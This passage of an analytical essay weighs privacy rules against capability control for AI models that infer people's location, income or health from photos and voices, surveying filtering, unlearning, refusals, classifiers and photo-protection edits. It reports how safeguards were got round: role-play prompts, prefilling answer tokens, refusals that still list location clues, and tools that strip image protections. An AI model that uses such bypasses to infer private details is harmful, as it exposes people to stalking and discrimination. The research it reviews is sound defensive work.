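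Mass surveillance is a better comparison to those risks. A government that could identify and locate everyone in a protest video might suppress its opposition for years. But governments can already buy face recognition software and train their own classifiers, so a general model probably adds less to their power than to a private stalker's. On present evidence, unintended inference should not be classed with biological weapons.

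The argument can hold without that comparison, because how severe a harm must be to justify a limit depends on how much the limit inconveniences people. Declining to give a stranger's home address inconveniences few people, so a moderate harm is enough to justify it. Withholding a whole model, or removing most of its information about places, would require a much more severe harm.

### Filtering the training data

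A developer can try to prevent an ability by removing the relevant material before training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A small classifier marks each token of the training text as medical or not, and the model then learns only from the unmarked ones. It minimizes

L = −Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

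where fᵢ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaces the marked tokens, so the model never sees them.

With stricter filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, needed about 7,000 times as much computation as a model trained on unfiltered text to reach the same error on medical articles. Removing whole documents slowed learning only about 30-fold. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on questions about biology and other subjects.

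The effect of filtering also survives some tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an open-weight model whose developers filtered text on dual-use biology out of its training data. The model's general abilities were unaffected, and it resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge.

Personal inference would be harder to filter out of training data than medical knowledge. Medicine has its own vocabulary, which a classifier can learn to spot, but almost every recording of speech contains an accent. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. If a developer removed captions that say where speakers come from, a model might still connect accents with places through what the speakers talk about. Nobody appears to have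 tested filtering against this kind of inference.

### Removing an ability from a finished model

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the ability. In its simplest form, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to minimize

L_keep(θ) − λ L_forget(θ),

where L_keep is the model's error on ordinary questions, L_forget is its error on the answers it should forget, and λ sets the balance. The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted answers wrong. Because L_forget has no upper limit, training can keep raising it until the model produces nonsense, a problem that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Output Suppression*.

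*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares several methods and finds that many substantially damage a model's general usefulness. One of the better ones, HFRU, can make a model forget particular faces. But according to *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), someone has to write the target words, their synonyms and the prompts by hand for each use. That is feasible for a list of public figures, but much less so for income, which a model might infer from a sofa, a street or a way of speaking.

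A more selective method first finds the parts of the model that carry the unwanted ability, then changes them in directions that other tasks use little. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that this kept about 95% of general usefulness across three model families, but a 95% average could also mean that 19 of 20 skills survived intact and one disappeared. The method slowed relearning, but the paper doesn't rule out recovery by other means. Rathi and Radford found filtering training data ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

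### Useful skills that rest on the same features

Removing an inference can damage other skills if they use the same information inside the model. Suppose that h is the model's internal vector for a recording, a is a direction of length one that indicates the personal attribute, and u is a direction of length one that a useful skill depends on. Erasing the attribute gives

h′ = h − (a·h)a,

and the useful signal becomes

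u·h′ = u·h − (a·u)(a·h).

If the two directions are perpendicular, a·u is zero and the erasure leaves the useful signal unchanged. If a·u is 0.8 and h varies equally in every direction, the erasure removes 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the useful signal. Real models are more complicated, but the calculation shows why the damage depends on how much the directions overlap.

In medicine, the useful inference and the harmful one may be the same. Slow, indistinct speech can help a doctor notice a movement disorder and help an insurer avoid the same patient. Accessibility tools have a similar problem. A speech recognizer has to represent slurring well to transcribe a person who slurs, and an app that describes the street to a blind user has to read the shop signs, which are also among the best clues to an exact location.

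Journalists use location clues to check whether a video of an airstrike shows the town the uploader claims. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also mentions faster disaster response and better navigation as benefits of locating images. A developer who removed this ability from a model would take it from all these people, which is a reason to consider controls on answers or users instead.

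### Refusals and output classifiers

To train a model to refuse, the developer replaces the term that rewards wrong answers with one that rewards a preset safe reply:

L_keep(θ) + λ L_refuse(θ).

The error L_refuse cannot fall below zero, so training is more stable than with simple unlearning. Cao and colleagues tested models trained this way on pictures that combined faces with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. Most of the methods worked well under normal use. But when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of the original model's answer, almost all the methods failed and the models gave the private details. The training had mainly changed the last few layers, but the models picked up the details in earlier layers.

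Cao and colleagues' alternative trains a model to produce similar internal vectors for a picture with the private details and a copy without them. This substantially reduced leaks, but the details were printed in the pictures, so the test covered disclosure rather than inference. Removing an address from a picture of a card is easy, but it is much less clear how to remove the signs of income from a picture of a living room.

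Refusals can also reveal most of an inference. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to locate photos, more than 94% of the refusals still described the relevant clues and withheld only the final location. A user could type those clues into a search engine. With role-playing prompts, both models answered every request, though their median error on pictures of people in private spaces was 5 to 6 km.

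A model that discloses less may also become less helpful. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 to match its answers to what people considered appropriate for each picture. The share of answers that were too precise fell from 40.7% to 12.3%, but the share that were too vague rose from 20.6% to 27.2%. They also tried steering, which estimates the appropriate level of detail from the model's internal state and adjusts that state while the model answers. Steering left more answers too precise than fine-tuning did (28.0%), but fewer too vague (17.7%). As with HearSay's protective prompt, the developer has to decide which kind of error matters more.

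An output classifier is a separate program that checks a model's answer and can block it. Related classifiers check the request or the model's internal state. All of these classifiers leave the model's skills intact, and the company can update them without retraining the model. But a classifier that checks only the text of an answer can't distinguish a museum's address from the address of a stranger's home. Rathi and Radford also note that people have found ways to get around these defenses with few resources.

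False alarms are another problem, as in tests for a rare illness. Suppose that one in 1,000 location requests concerns a stranger's home, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but they show how even a good classifier could mostly block harmless requests.

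### Identity checks and restricted access

A company can reserve an ability for users whose identity or purpose it has checked. For example, it could give precise locations to rescue services and newsrooms but only the city to everyone else. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions a training technique that can produce two models, one with a dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it. ByteDance applies the same idea commercially by allowing access to real people's likenesses only under contract.

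There is little evidence about how well such checks would work against personal inference. A stalker may have a valid passport and no criminal record, so the main benefit might be that the company can tell the police who made a request. The company would also have to handle its users' identity documents, which creates a new privacy risk. Freelance reporters and small charities would probably find it harder to qualify than large newsrooms would.

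### Protecting a picture before posting it

People can also change a picture so that models misread it. The simplest approach, removing revealing objects, often fails because the remaining clues are enough for the model to draw the same inference. In *GeoCloak*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed a Tiffany & Co. storefront from a photo of Columbus, Ohio, and the model still named the right city. When they instead added a plaque about the Cuban writer José Martí, the model placed the photo in Coral Gables, Florida.

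One system tries removing, replacing and adding a clue in a photo, and keeps the version that moves one model's answer the farthest. OpenAI's o3 placed 28.6% of the unedited photos in the right city. Removing a clue alone lowered that to 22.1%, adding a false clue to 13.2%, and choosing the best of the three edits to 9.4%.

Shi and colleagues take this further with GeoShift, which looks for a distant place with a similar climate and terrain and edits several small clues to suggest that location. In a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, two place names and the flag so that the scene appeared to be in Sydney. Yan and colleagues' GeoEdit also edits revealing clues, and tests each edit by having a model try to locate the edited photo.

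Perturbation methods leave the objects in place and alter the whole image slightly. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, applied this to questions about eight attributes, including income, health and occupation. For a picture I, they look for a protected version I′ that minimizes

λ_p L_private(I′) + λ_u L_useful(I′), with no color value changing by more than 6 out of 255.

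L_private is low when the model declines questions about personal attributes, and L_useful is low when it still answers ordinary questions. The calculation requires access to the model's parameters, so the protection is closely tailored to that model. Wang and colleagues instead use GeoCLIP, an openly available model that matches pictures with coordinates, to guide their perturbation, and they test the perturbation on commercial models.

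The table gives percentages. For the methods against location, the measure is how often a model found the right place.

| Method | Measure | Before | After | Effect on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoShift | Within 1 km | 17–26 | 2–4 | Also works on GPT-5-mini |
| GeoEdit | Within 1 km | 20–30 | 2–4 | Similar on all six tested |
| GeoCloak | Right city | 13–45 | 1–12 | These figures are for seven models not used to make the edits |
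| Wang and colleagues | Within 1 km | 7–19 | 0–4 | These figures are for five commercial models |
| Fan and colleagues | Attribute questions answered | 77–94 | 14–25 | Little protection |

When Fan and colleagues tested their protected pictures on models they had not targeted, the models still answered between 66% and 93% of the attribute questions that the researchers had not used to create the protection. The researchers measured whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right, so even on the targeted model the method mainly produces refusals. The models they used are also old. There is much better evidence for hiding a location than for hiding an income or illness.

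The better location methods keep pictures fairly natural. Twenty volunteers judged 85% of GeoCloak's pictures natural, compared with 98% of the originals. Three expert raters gave Wang and colleagues' pictures more than 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the original. When two people compared GeoEdit's pictures with the originals, one was almost evenly split, and the other preferred the original 60% of the time. But a natural-looking picture can still be misleading. Friends who saw the edited ship might believe the photographer had been to Australia, and a journalist could no longer use the photo as evidence.

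These methods hide the street where a picture was taken better than they hide the country. After GeoCloak's edits, GPT-5 still identified the right country for 83% of the pictures, down from 99%. The edits may be enough to hide a home from a stalker, but not to hide a refugee's new country from a hostile government.

Attackers can also adapt. Asking Gemini-3-Flash for three possible locations instead of one raised the share of GeoShift's pictures with a guess within a kilometer from 3.8% to 9.0%. In 65% of GeoShift's failures, the model had detected that some clues didn't fit together. A program that removes perturbations from images weakened Wang and colleagues' method. On a set of especially revealing photos, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy within a kilometer from 0% to 13%, compared with 20% for cleaned photos that had never been protected.

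GeoShift edits a picture for 3 to 6 cents, but its best version sends the original to a commercial model, so users must trust the company that runs it. A commercial service made the edits even when the researchers planned them with a model on their own hardware, and Gemini-3-Flash still placed 9.3% of those edited pictures within a kilometer of their true location. Wang and colleagues' method takes about two minutes per picture on a powerful graphics card. Neither method helps people who appear in the background of someone else's photo or whose pictures are already online.

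### Open models, specialized tools and hidden risks

Critics of capability control can point out that users of open-weight models are able to remove refusals and ignore access rules. Filtering is the main safeguard that could remain after release, but it may be less durable here than in biology, because few people have good data on how to make a weapon, while many have photographs with known locations or recordings of people whose age and region they know. In a study by He and colleagues, recordings from only 800 speakers greatly improved a small open model. A defender of control could answer that many stalkers will use whatever app is already on their phone, so safeguards on popular services still prevent some harm. How much they prevent depends on how far open models lag behind. Wang and colleagues tested only commercial models because they considered open ones unable to locate photos precisely,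 but open models may catch up.

Specialized tools weaken the case for capability control more for faces and voices than for locations. Dedicated software compares faces and voices far better than general models do, so limiting a chatbot would barely affect a determined person who can get that software. For identifying locations, general models are often better than specialized tools and easier to get, so controlling them would probably achieve more.

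Refusals can also hide a risk, since a refusal rate doesn't measure what a model can infer or whether it silently acts on an inference. This is a good reason not to treat refusals as evidence of safety, but a developer can still train a model to refuse and publish how accurately the model inferred personal attributes before that training.

### Comparing the two framings

| | Privacy problem | Capability-control problem |
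|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Organizations that infer or use personal attributes, and regulators | Model developers and the companies that host models |
| When | When an organization plans or makes an inference | Before release, and again when a model gains new tools |
| On what evidence | Records of what the organization did with information about a person | Tests of what the model can infer, and estimates of the harm |
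| Cases it tends to miss | Private users, inferences that leave no record, and abilities nobody has used yet | Weak inferences that organizations act on, specialized tools, and models already released |

An insurer that raises premiums because of an unreliable voice test could harm thousands of people. A capability test might not flag the model behind the voice test, because its accuracy is so low. Privacy law can still constrain the insurer, which has records and legal duties. It is much less likely to constrain someone who runs an open model at home to find a former partner, but a limit built into the model might have stopped that search, if it could survive fine-tuning.

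Each approach can also produce evidence that the other can use. Developers could measure what their models infer without refusals, publish the results, and limit abilities that can cause irreversible harm and have few legitimate uses. Regulators could use those results to judge whether a model is reasonably likely to identify the person behind a photo. Complaints and court cases would show how often people are harmed and how badly, which is the evidence the capability argument most lacks. Companies that build products on a model could test those products for silent inference, since the model's developer can't foresee every hiring tool or travel assistant.

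How to divide the effort depends on judgments that the evidence doesn't settle. If open models will soon match commercial ones, there is reason to do more of the work before release, because later safeguards would reach fewer users. If most of the harm comes from employers and insurers, enforcing privacy rules would prevent more of it and leave the same abilities available to doctors, blind users and reporters.
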